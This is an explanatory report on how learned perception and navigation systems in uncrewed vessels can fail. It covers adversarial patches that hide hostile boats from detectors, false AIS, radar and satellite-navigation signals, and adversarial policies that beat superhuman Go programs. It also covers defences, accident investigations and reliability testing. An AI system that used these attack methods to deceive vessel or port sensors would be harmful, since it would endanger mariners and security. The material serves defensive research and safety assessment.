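| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch, camera only | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (training on patches) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | – |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | – |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | – |

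The system rejected the patches completely because they created a phantom object in the camera image with no matching radar or AIS contact. It was much less effective against altered pixels. The error fell by 35%, but average confidence in the phantom contacts fell only from 0.69 to 0.54, well above the detector's default threshold of 0.3. That attack targeted the radar and AIS detectors together, so the false contacts could probably support each other.

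The same explanation may apply to false AIS and radar signals, since a single false contact has nothing to confirm it, while three or five can sometimes match. The error fell by only 20% with three false contacts and 29% with five. Walter and colleagues attribute the better result with five to the extra information available for the checks, but this does not explain why a single contact was easiest to reject.

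JPEG compression did better than the combined system against altered pixels because it discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation, but it can also discard a distant buoy. Its results varied more from image to image than the combined system's, and other researchers have designed perturbations that survive it. Compression cannot help against false AIS messages.

The combined system was slower than the separate detectors, taking 0.28 seconds on average to produce a result compared with 0.10, though the researchers had not optimised the code. A more serious concern is that a rule that lowers confidence in unconfirmed contacts could remove a real object from the planner's list if only one sensor detects it, as might happen with the kayak that has no AIS and a weak radar echo. In normal conditions the combined system was better on average, but its errors covered a wider range, which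 suggests that it did worse on some real contacts.

A second sensor can also help less against an adversary than the usual calculation suggests. If a camera and a radar each miss 5% of vessels and their failures are independent, both miss the same vessel in only 0.25% of cases. An adversary who deceives both sensors makes them fail together, so the protection depends on how hard it is to deceive both consistently. The Plymouth researchers assume that matching a large ship's radar echo is very difficult. That is reasonable for many adversaries, but their experiments did not measure the difficulty.

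### False positions

AIS was designed for cooperation between ships, and a receiver has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. A false message can report a ship that doesn't exist or give the wrong position for a real one. The vessel can look for a radar echo at the reported position, but beyond radar range it may have nothing to compare the message with.

False satellite-navigation signals change the vessel's estimate of its own position. The camera and radar still record the surroundings correctly, but the vessel may leave its planned route while its estimated position remains on it. Jamming blocks the signals instead, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position.

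A false position would also disrupt the comparison between radar and AIS. Radar measures where a ship is relative to the vessel, while AIS gives the ship's latitude and longitude. If the vessel's own position is wrong by 500 metres, every accurate AIS position will appear 500 metres from its radar echo. A system that examined contacts one by one might conclude that every other ship was reporting a false position. If it examined them together, the identical offset would suggest an error in its own position. The Plymouth experiments did not include this case.

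Other checks on position include radar ranges to a charted coastline, depth soundings, and inertial sensors, which need no outside signal but drift over time. A submerged AUV can't receive satellite signals, so an adversary can't use them to mislead it during a dive. However, a false position received at the surface just before the dive would carry over into its underwater navigation.

### Patches and disguised boats

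Recent attacks on ships and ports have made it urgent to recognise hostile USVs. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how well detectors can pick them out among ordinary boats in images from shore cameras. The detectors belonged to the same families that developers use on vessels. They found 91% to 96% of the hostile craft in the test images when the craft were not disguised.

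Reifschneider then added computer-generated patches to the boats' hulls in the images, restricting them to colours and textures that a printer could reproduce. The success rate depended on what the attacker knew:

- **The detector itself.** Patches hid the boat in 18% of attempts against a small detector and 23% against a large one.
- **A related detector of another size.** The rate was 18% to 29%.
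- **A detector with a different architecture.** The rate fell to between 5% and 8%.

Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so the difference between the first two cases may be due to chance. The drop for a different architecture is larger and suggests that keeping the choice of model secret has some value. Severe glare or spray raised the success rate by up to 22 percentage points, not counting boats that the weather alone had hidden.

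None of the 420 patch configurations made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. The configurations reused the same few dozen images, so they are considerably weaker evidence than 420 independent attempts, which would have shown that the true success rate was very probably below 1%. Reifschneider also used only one method of designing patches, and a more effective attack may exist. In earlier research that Reifschneider cites, patches on cars made a detector report a bus in more than 90% of trials.

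Whether an attack hides a boat or changes its label matters because ports also use radar. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, the radar still tracks it, and software can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. A boat that physically resembles a fishing boat or pleasure craft causes no such mismatch, because both the camera and the radar detect it and only the label is wrong.

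Reifschneider's defence compares the camera's label with the boat's movement. One check raises an alarm if the boat is unusually fast for its apparent type, and another if it is approaching the protected site unusually quickly. Reifschneider set the alarm levels using the movements of ordinary vessels in one week of American AIS data. To simulate attacks, Reifschneider took real approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a computer-generated run towards the site.

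The approach check raised an alarm in 94% to 95% of cases where an apparent pleasure boat began a direct run at 15 to 20 knots within four nautical miles. The speed check raised one in only about 12%, because many genuine pleasure boats travel that fast. Three statistical models, all more complicated than the approach check, performed worse than it did. The camera's label contributed less than the design suggests. The approach check still caught 90% to 91% of the runs when the alarm level was the same for every type of vessel.

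Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary approaches, but on 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. At a port with 100 ordinary pleasure-boat approaches a day, that would mean about 12 false alarms. Some simulated attacks escaped both checks, though these generally took longer to arrive, and others triggered an alarm with little time left to respond.

All of these tests were digital, and nobody put a patch on a real hull. They used AIS tracks in place of radar, which is noisier and can lose a target or confuse two boats. The simulation also assumed that the software always matched each radar track to the right boat in the camera image. Reifschneider presents the results as a way to decide what to test next, and they support little more than that.

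### Sonar

There is much less research on attacks against sonar models. Aubard and colleagues describe a handful of studies, all of which alter recorded data. One designs perturbations for side-scan images using the same reflection model that relates brightness to the angle of the seabed. Others measure the effect of calculated noise on detectors and on networks that classify sound recordings. These studies show that sonar networks have the same mathematical weakness as camera networks, but not how easily an attacker could exploit it underwater. A printed pattern has no particular effect on sonar, so the attacker would have to change the echoes.

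Natural failures can look much like attacks. During one windy survey, an AUV was operating at the surface and its sonar occasionally came out of the water. This left black lines across the image, and the detector missed a wall. Aubard and colleagues later searched for perturbations resembling this loss of signal and retrained the detector on them, which improved its robustness by at most 1.85%. Another team added adversarial noise during training and reported a gain of 8.9% in mean average precision. The two figures measure different things on different data, so they don't show which method is better.

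### Superhuman Go programs

More capable models can still have these weaknesses. The board game Go is a good test because the best programs play far better than any human and their opponents can only make legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's parameters.

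In *Adversarial policies in Go*, an attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program playing at superhuman strength, although training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo by leading it into positions where it failed to protect a large ring of stones. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several programs. The paper lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness.

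KataGo had become extremely strong by playing against itself, but those games seldom exposed this mistake. Its worst-case results were therefore terrible even though its average results were excellent. The same could be true of a collision-avoidance system with a flawless record in ordinary traffic.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

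- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developer added examples of the losing positions to its training. The new version defeated the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. When KataGo examined 16 times as many positions, the rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games when KataGo searched less, though still at superhuman strength.
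- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games at a moderate level of search.
- **A different architecture.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The resulting program, which was close to superhuman, still lost to the same kind of attack.

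The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program had time to search. But they mostly protected it against the attacks it had trained on, and small variations that a human player could handle easily still defeated it.

The comparison with ships is limited because the Go attackers could practise as often as they liked against an unchanging copy of their opponent, while someone trying to deceive a vessel at sea may get only a few attempts. But an attacker who obtains the vessel's software, or builds a good imitation of it, can practise just as freely. Bauza's detector, for example, used private training data but started from a publicly available model, which an attacker could also use to build an imitation.

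### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the search for weaknesses part of the training process. Instead of minimising the average loss on the original images, developers choose the parameters θ to minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)].

At each step of adversarial training, the software looks for a harmful change to the current images and then adjusts the network to handle it. If each search takes ten steps of its own, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The network may also become less accurate on ordinary images. Because the search covers only the changes the developers specified, a network trained against slight changes to every pixel may have no protection against a patch.

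The Plymouth team used a version of adversarial training that takes less computation. They generated 197 patches in advance and added them to the camera detector's training data, where they made up about 10% of the total. The error under attack fell by 22%, but accuracy in normal conditions also fell slightly. The detector's average confidence in phantom objects fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. The combined sensor system did far better in the same test, but full adversarial training would have been a stronger baseline.

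### Certified robustness

An adversarially trained model may still be vulnerable to attacks that a better search would find. Certified robustness methods rule this out for a limited set of input changes by proving that none of them can alter the model's output.

A simple certificate works as follows. Suppose a classifier's highest score exceeds the next highest by *m*, and no score can change by more than *K* for each unit of change in the input. After a change of size *r*, the highest score has fallen by at most *Kr* and any other has risen by at most *Kr*. The lead is therefore at least *m* − 2*Kr*, and the label cannot change as long as

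*r* < *m* / (2*K*).

With a lead of 0.6 and *K* = 3, the certificate guarantees that no change smaller than 0.1 can alter the model's prediction, however the adversary searches for one.

For a large network, the easily calculated values of *K* are often so high that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Developers can train a network to have a smaller *K*, but this usually makes it less accurate. More precise methods of formal verification need a great deal of computation, and Aubard and colleagues note that the existing tools mainly handle classifiers, with limited support for the detectors that vessels use. Certified scores can also vary widely between copies of the same network, as they did in the experiment with images of Mars.

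A certificate also applies only to the kind of change it describes. A patch alters a small part of the image by a large amount, so a guarantee about slight changes to every pixel does not cover it. No certificate of this kind can help with a hostile boat that really looks like a fishing boat, because "fishing boat" is a reasonable reading of the image. Recognising that the boat is hostile takes evidence from outside the image, such as how it moves.

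## Have such failures caused accidents?

No published investigation has traced an accident at sea to a learned model that failed to generalise. In the best-documented marine case, a 2024 collision on Lake Erie, the USV had no means of assessing nearby traffic, so a generalisation failure was not the cause. For most of the other accidents, too little information is public to tell whether a model failed in this way. The clearest perception failure happened on the road, where investigators reconstructed how a test car's software classified a pedestrian in the 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

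To attribute an accident to a generalisation failure, an investigator must establish that a learned model was influencing the vessel at the time, that the sensors recorded the hazard, that the model's output was wrong, and that a correct output would have left enough time to avoid the accident. The investigator must also rule out hardware faults and ordinary software bugs. Nearly all of this depends on recordings from the vessel.

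### Lake Erie, August 2024

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 13.7-metre pleasure boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a 4.8-metre USV that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using to collect water samples off Monroe, Michigan. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and wrecked the USV, a SeaTrac SP-48 worth about $186,000.

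The USV was holding its position using software that sent it back to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 46-metre radius. This simple rule takes no account of other boats. A pilot was monitoring the USV from home, with its navigation cameras and video recording switched off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026).

In findings published in October 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the USV "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action" (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The pilot's passive monitoring did not make up for this in an area busy with pleasure boats. These findings rule out a generalisation failure, since the cameras were off and no learned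 model was keeping a lookout. Running the cameras with even a mediocre detector might have improved the lookout.

The pleasure boat's operator had little chance of seeing the USV, whose hull showed only about 30 centimetres above the water in waves of about 90 centimetres. The hull was fibreglass and would have reflected little radar. The pleasure boat had no AIS or radar running, which was legal for its size. In their accounts of the NTSB report, The Maritime Executive writes that AIS would have revealed the USV, while Schuler writes that the AIS sets typical of local pleasure boats were unlikely to detect it.

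Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, lists the six recommendations by recipient:

- **US Coast Guard.** Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including their visibility and collision avoidance, and write those standards into federal regulations.
- **NOAA.** Make uncrewed vessels sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate, test whether boaters can detect them, and match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
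- **SeaTrac.** Redesign the SP-48 to make it easier to see, as far as practicable.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, and none mentions learned models, though a collision-avoidance standard would presumably cover vessels that use them. In June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard issued guidance to its local commanders, *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations*, which excludes NOAA research craft up to 35 feet long. The SP-48 is less than half that length. Commanders can still intervene over an immediate safety concern, but otherwise the safety of such craft depends largely on NOAA's own procedures.

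### X18 and Iceni Legend, September 2025

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the USV X18 and the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. The 4.58-metre X18 was doing an underwater survey, and the 22.4-metre Iceni Legend was taking people to a turbine. Nobody was hurt. Iceni Legend returned to port with a damaged bow. X18 sank, and its wreck is still on the seabed.

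The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has finished investigating the collision but has not published its causes. MAIB published its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) because UK regulations require one when the full report will take more than a year. The investigators considered the weather, the two vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other, and the regulations. The interim report does not describe X18's software or identify who was monitoring it.

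MAIB's published account of the X18 collision records clear skies and a low sun. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, warns that glare on the water can hide small, low craft from a human lookout. Glare can also blind a camera, but the sun may have had nothing to do with the collision. The account is not enough to determine whether a learned model contributed, and any recordings stored only on board sank with X18.

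### US Navy drone boats, summer 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who, citing a preliminary investigation, blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

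The Navy would not tell DefenseScoop whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to a person, but the Navy statement that DefenseScoop quotes does not. A learned model is an unlikely cause in either case, because a boat under tow should not start its engine, however well or badly it perceives its surroundings. A mistaken instruction or a fault in how the boat handled commands is more likely.

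The collision a few weeks later is harder to classify. During another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its side at speed and vaulted over it. Reuters obtained video of the collision. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

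If that account is right, at least part of the problem was a fault in the connection between software programs, which is a bug or a design error rather than a generalisation failure. The account doesn't explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one. The boat may have had no obstacle detection running, or its detector may have missed an unfamiliar low grey hull. The detector may instead have recognised the hull but never passed the information to the steering software. Nobody outside the programme can tell which happened, so a generalisation failure remains possible.

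### The Uber crash in Tempe, March 2018

The NTSB had much better evidence after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing, as the car approached at about 71 km/h with a safety operator at the wheel. Investigators used the car's logs to list how its software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go. The table summarises the sequence in the NTSB's 2019 report.

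| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

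The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. With firm braking (7 metres per second squared), the car could have stopped in about 28 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

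When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Firm braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 27 km/h, if the brakes had responded at once.

The software's changing classification of Herzberg looks like a generalisation failure, although the NTSB's account doesn't establish how many people pushing bicycles were in the training data. The discarded history and the one-second delay were engineering decisions. Uber had also disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the safety operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors but gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, so a search of accident reports by probable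 cause would class this crash as driver distraction.

Less detail is public about later cases involving driverless cars. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025, it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

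The recall summaries describe what the cars did, but not whether a learned model or a written rule was at fault. Chains across driveways may have been missing from the training data. School buses are common, so the software may have failed in deciding how to respond to one. The Phoenix collisions show how one weakness can cause repeated accidents, since every car in a fleet normally runs the same software. The same would be true of a fleet of identical survey vessels.

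### Why there are so few marine cases

Few uncrewed vessels are in operation, so few could have had accidents. X18 was one of 31 that its owner, XOCEAN, operated, according to Riviera (2025). The US Coast Guard used six in its 2026 evaluation of uncrewed vessels on the Great Lakes, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). Even if all six had sailed continuously from the start of April to the end of November, they would have accumulated only four vessel-years. Regulation may be one reason there are so few. Officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that companies had complained about the cost of meeting minimum crew requirements, saying it could discourage them from developing autonomous vessels.

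People also watch most of these vessels. The Great Lakes craft have collision-avoidance AI, but operators monitor them around the clock and can take manual control, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). If a detector misses a kayak and the operator steers round it, there is no accident to investigate. A log of such interventions would be far more useful for assessing the detector than a list of collisions, if operators noted why they took over.

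Records are often missing or incomplete. The Lake Erie USV was not recording video, and X18's wreck cannot be reached. Where the Coast Guard permits trials of autonomous systems on inspected vessels, its guidance only encourages owners to record hours of use and alarms, which would not reveal a missed detection. Investigators need the original sensor data as well as the model's output, but raw video takes far more storage than a list of detections.

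Navies have the most ambitious programmes and the strongest reasons for secrecy. BlackSea, which made one of the boats in the California collision, had delivered more than 100 of that type by August 2025, according to The Maritime Executive. Published accident reports would help other operators but could also help an opponent find a weakness to exploit.

Even a well-documented failure may be hard to find later. MAIB's summary form for the X18 collision has entries for the type of casualty, the stage of the voyage and the weather, but none for the vessel's mode of control or the performance of its software. Since 2021, US road regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but the Coast Guard's 2026 guidance has no equivalent requirement for vessels.

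Voluntary collections have the opposite problem, because they can include cases on very little evidence. The AI Incident Database lists the June 2025 capsizing under several "alleged" AI systems, based on one press report. A count of its entries would include an accident that probably had nothing to do with a learned model.

Confidential reports describe other incidents that never reach an official investigation. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized on its way home after commercial pressure had extended its mission beyond the planned weather limits. The operators had taken the vessel outside its design domain, so a perception error isn't needed to explain the capsize. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* of yachts concerns a harbour so crowded that neither the USV nor its support vessel could manoeuvre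 safely.

### What the accidents can tell us about risk

The failure rate of learned models at sea cannot be calculated from public information, because neither the number of failures nor the amount of operation is public. Failures may have occurred even though none has been confirmed as the cause of an accident. If, for illustration, generalisation failures had caused ten accidents, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of leaving adequate recordings and leading to a published explanation, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would still be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

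The accidents are better evidence of other hazards than of generalisation failure. Official findings or insiders' accounts have cited small craft that other boaters can't see, remote pilots who aren't watching, and programs that fail to exchange information. Operators can reduce these risks now, and a more accurate model would not remove them.

The Lake Erie and Tempe collisions also give reason to doubt that a human supervisor will catch a model's mistakes. In both, a person was nominally monitoring the machine but did not prevent the collision. These cases show that supervision can fail, but not how often, because accident reports rarely include successful interventions. For the same reason, a good safety record from closely supervised vessels is weak evidence of how they would perform unsupervised.

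## Can testing before deployment show that a learned system is safe?

Testing can support a modest safety claim if the tests match the conditions of use and nobody changes the software afterwards. A vehicle that runs for 30,000 hours without failing provides good evidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours. To provide equally good evidence that it fails less than once in a million hours, it would have to run for 342 years without failing. Engineers have tried to support the stronger claim with evidence from earlier systems, larger fleets, mathematical proofs and simulation. These methods help, but they depend on assumptions that are often harder to check than a count of hours.

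### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). An assessor wants to claim that λ is below a limit *r*. If the claim is false, λ is at least *r*, so the chance of a failure-free test is at most e^(−*rT*). For 95% confidence, the assessor makes the test long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

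e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

| Claim: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running continuously | 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The 95% means that a system no better than the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. Good systems can also fail the test. A vehicle whose true failure rate is one per 20,000 hours, twice as good as the 10,000-hour claim requires, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. One that is ten times as good as required has a 74% chance. Good systems are more likely to pass a test that allows one failure, but that test takes about 47,400 hours.

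For a function that a vessel uses only occasionally, such as an emergency stop, the assessor can count uses instead of hours. About 300 successful stops in a row support the claim that fewer than one in 100 will fail.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A detector's failures can be hard to notice, because a missed buoy leaves no trace in the output. If observers notice only half of the failures, the test has to be twice as long, or 60,000 hours for the 10,000-hour claim. A test at sea therefore needs an independent record of what was there, such as one from a human lookout or a second set of sensors.

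### The conditions behind the rule

The rule holds only if the test hours are a fair sample of the operational profile, the mix of conditions in use. Suppose 1% of a 30,000-hour test took place in fog. The vehicle's 300 failure-free hours in fog support only the claim that it fails there less than once in 100 hours. If its next job is on a coast with fog 30% of the time, the test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 × 1/100, or about one in 333 hours. The original claim of one in 10,000 was valid only for the mix of conditions in the test.

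A large fleet can quickly log the required number of test hours, but those hours may not be independent or representative of the conditions the system will face in use. A hundred vehicles can log 30,000 hours in under two weeks. If they all work in one bay in summer, they share the same weather, seabed and traffic, so the hours are far from independent and give no evidence about winter. Test hours also cannot represent operation against an opponent who chooses inputs that make the model fail.

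The software must also stay the same throughout testing. If a developer corrects a failure and continues, the hours before the correction were spent testing a different program. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that there is no limit to how much a bad correction can increase the failure rate. With conventional software, an engineer can at least examine which lines changed, but retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters.

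Frequent updates therefore limit how low a failure rate even a busy fleet can demonstrate. If an operator ran 31 survey vessels continuously, as many as XOCEAN had, and updated their software every month, the fleet would accumulate about 22,600 hours between updates. A month without failures would support a claim of less than one failure in about 7,500 hours, and under a strict reading of the rule, the count would restart after each update.

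### The 1993 arguments about very high reliability

Two 1993 papers considered software, particularly in aircraft, whose failure could kill many people. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Few survey vessels need to be that reliable, but the same arguments apply whenever the required failure rate is too low to test directly.

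In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing that failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

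Butler and Finelli then considered whether finding and correcting bugs could provide the evidence sooner. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the required level. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, while those that rarely cause failures take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

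Redundancy is the usual way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If three separately written programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can test whether failures are independent when they are this rare. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An assessor who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three failures in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

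Separately developed programs can fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million test cases and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version. The same is likely true of learned detectors. Two networks trained separately on clear images may both miss a hull in fog, so multiplying their error rates would make the pair seem much safer than it is.

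### Replies from experience and prior evidence

The strongest reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Engineers know who built a system, how they built it and how its predecessors performed. Littlewood and Strigini include such knowledge through Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. In a simple case of their model, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

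(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*).

Here *b* represents the prior belief and works like a credit of failure-free hours. With no credit, a system that has run for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. With a credit of one million hours, the same system has about a 50% chance of surviving another million, but almost all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, because the test added only 0.1% to the total hours.

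The argument therefore depends on how an assessor can justify giving credit for earlier evidence. A developer might cite 20,000 failure-free hours with an earlier detector. If the new detector has a different design, training set or sonar, it is unclear how many of those hours should count. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products. A good development record also gives limited support. Under their assumptions, if a company's last ten products all met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far short of the confidence needed to claim a very low failure rate.

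In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the lowest failure rate that can be shown for software depends on the system, the available evidence and the required confidence, and that it changes as experience accumulates. A small program with one task is easier to assess than a large one with many. They therefore reject the 1993 papers' occasional use as proof that software can never be shown to fail less often than, say, once in 10,000 uses. They also accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, although this raises new doubts about the simulator and about the software that judges whether each result is correct.

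*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Another reply is to design the whole system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that did not let assessors assume safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required. For a survey vessel, this might mean a simple, independent system that stops the boat near an obstacle. A developer could then realistically test whether the learned detector met its required failure rate, although the assessor would still have to consider what might make both systems fail together.

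### Estimating errors condition by condition

A test set usually gives one overall accuracy figure, which is not a reliability estimate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, give three reasons for this. The test set rarely matches the operational profile, it covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and it doesn't measure how the model responds to small changes around each test image.

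In a later version of this work, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method that addresses all three problems. It estimates λ, now the probability that a classifier will get its next input wrong. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions, called cells, and adds up their contributions:

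λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the model's error rate within that cell.

For example, suppose there are only three cells. They account for 70%, 25% and 5% of inputs in use, and the model's error rates in them are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The overall error rate is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.32%.

The rarest cell contributes about three-quarters of the total. If that condition became twice as common, an assessor could update the estimate by changing the weights, without retesting the model.

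Dong and colleagues first demonstrated the method on points in a square, where the task was to predict which of two classes each point belonged to. It has four steps:

1. **Divide the inputs.** The cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. The researchers measured the smallest distance between points of different classes, 0.004013, and chose cells with sides of 0.004. This gave 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
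2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** They smoothed the collected points into a continuous density, which is higher where points are more common. This works without labels, so data from ordinary operation would be suitable.
3. **Estimate the error in each cell.** A labelled point gives the correct answer for its cell. In a cell without one, the researchers took the model's most common prediction as correct. They then tried random inputs within each cell and counted the errors. If a cell contained points with conflicting labels, they assumed that the model was always wrong there.
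4. **Combine the results.** They multiplied each cell's error rate by its probability, added the products and calculated an upper confidence limit from the uncertainty in the individual estimates.

The estimated error rate was 0.489%, with an upper confidence limit of 0.490%, although the model had misclassified 1.8% of the test points. If those points represented the conditions of use, the two error rates should measure the same thing. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness, since it gave few wrong answers within the cells. The rule for cells without labels may also have contributed, because if the model is wrong throughout such a cell, its wrong answer becomes the standard and the method records no errors. The upper limit doesn't account for this possibility.

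### The simulated AUV

Images are much harder to divide into cells than points in a square. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and splitting each number's range in two would give 2 to the power of 196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They selected a limited number of images, tested small changes to each one, and weighted the results by how common that kind of image was.

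The researchers tried this on a simulated BlueROV2, which had to follow a route, inspect underwater equipment and return to a docking cage. Its camera detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage. They collected training images in a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated wave tank.

Dong and colleagues traced how each of the detector's errors could lead to an accident. For example, if the detector mistakes a pipe for something else, the route-planning software may bring the vehicle too close to it. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, can then convert an acceptable accident rate into a maximum error rate for the detector. They suggest basing the acceptable accident rate on the performance of human divers or remote operators, but found too little data on either to set a figure.

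The method distinguished between versions of the detector. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mAP50 on ordinary test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but also lowered its estimated error rate, because the detector coped better with small changes. In a second study, in which a real ground vehicle had to recognise traffic signs, adversarial training reduced mAP50 from 0.99 to 0.80. The researchers concluded that such a large loss of accuracy on ordinary images could make the system less reliable overall. A developer who looked only at accuracy or only at robustness could have chosen the wrong version.

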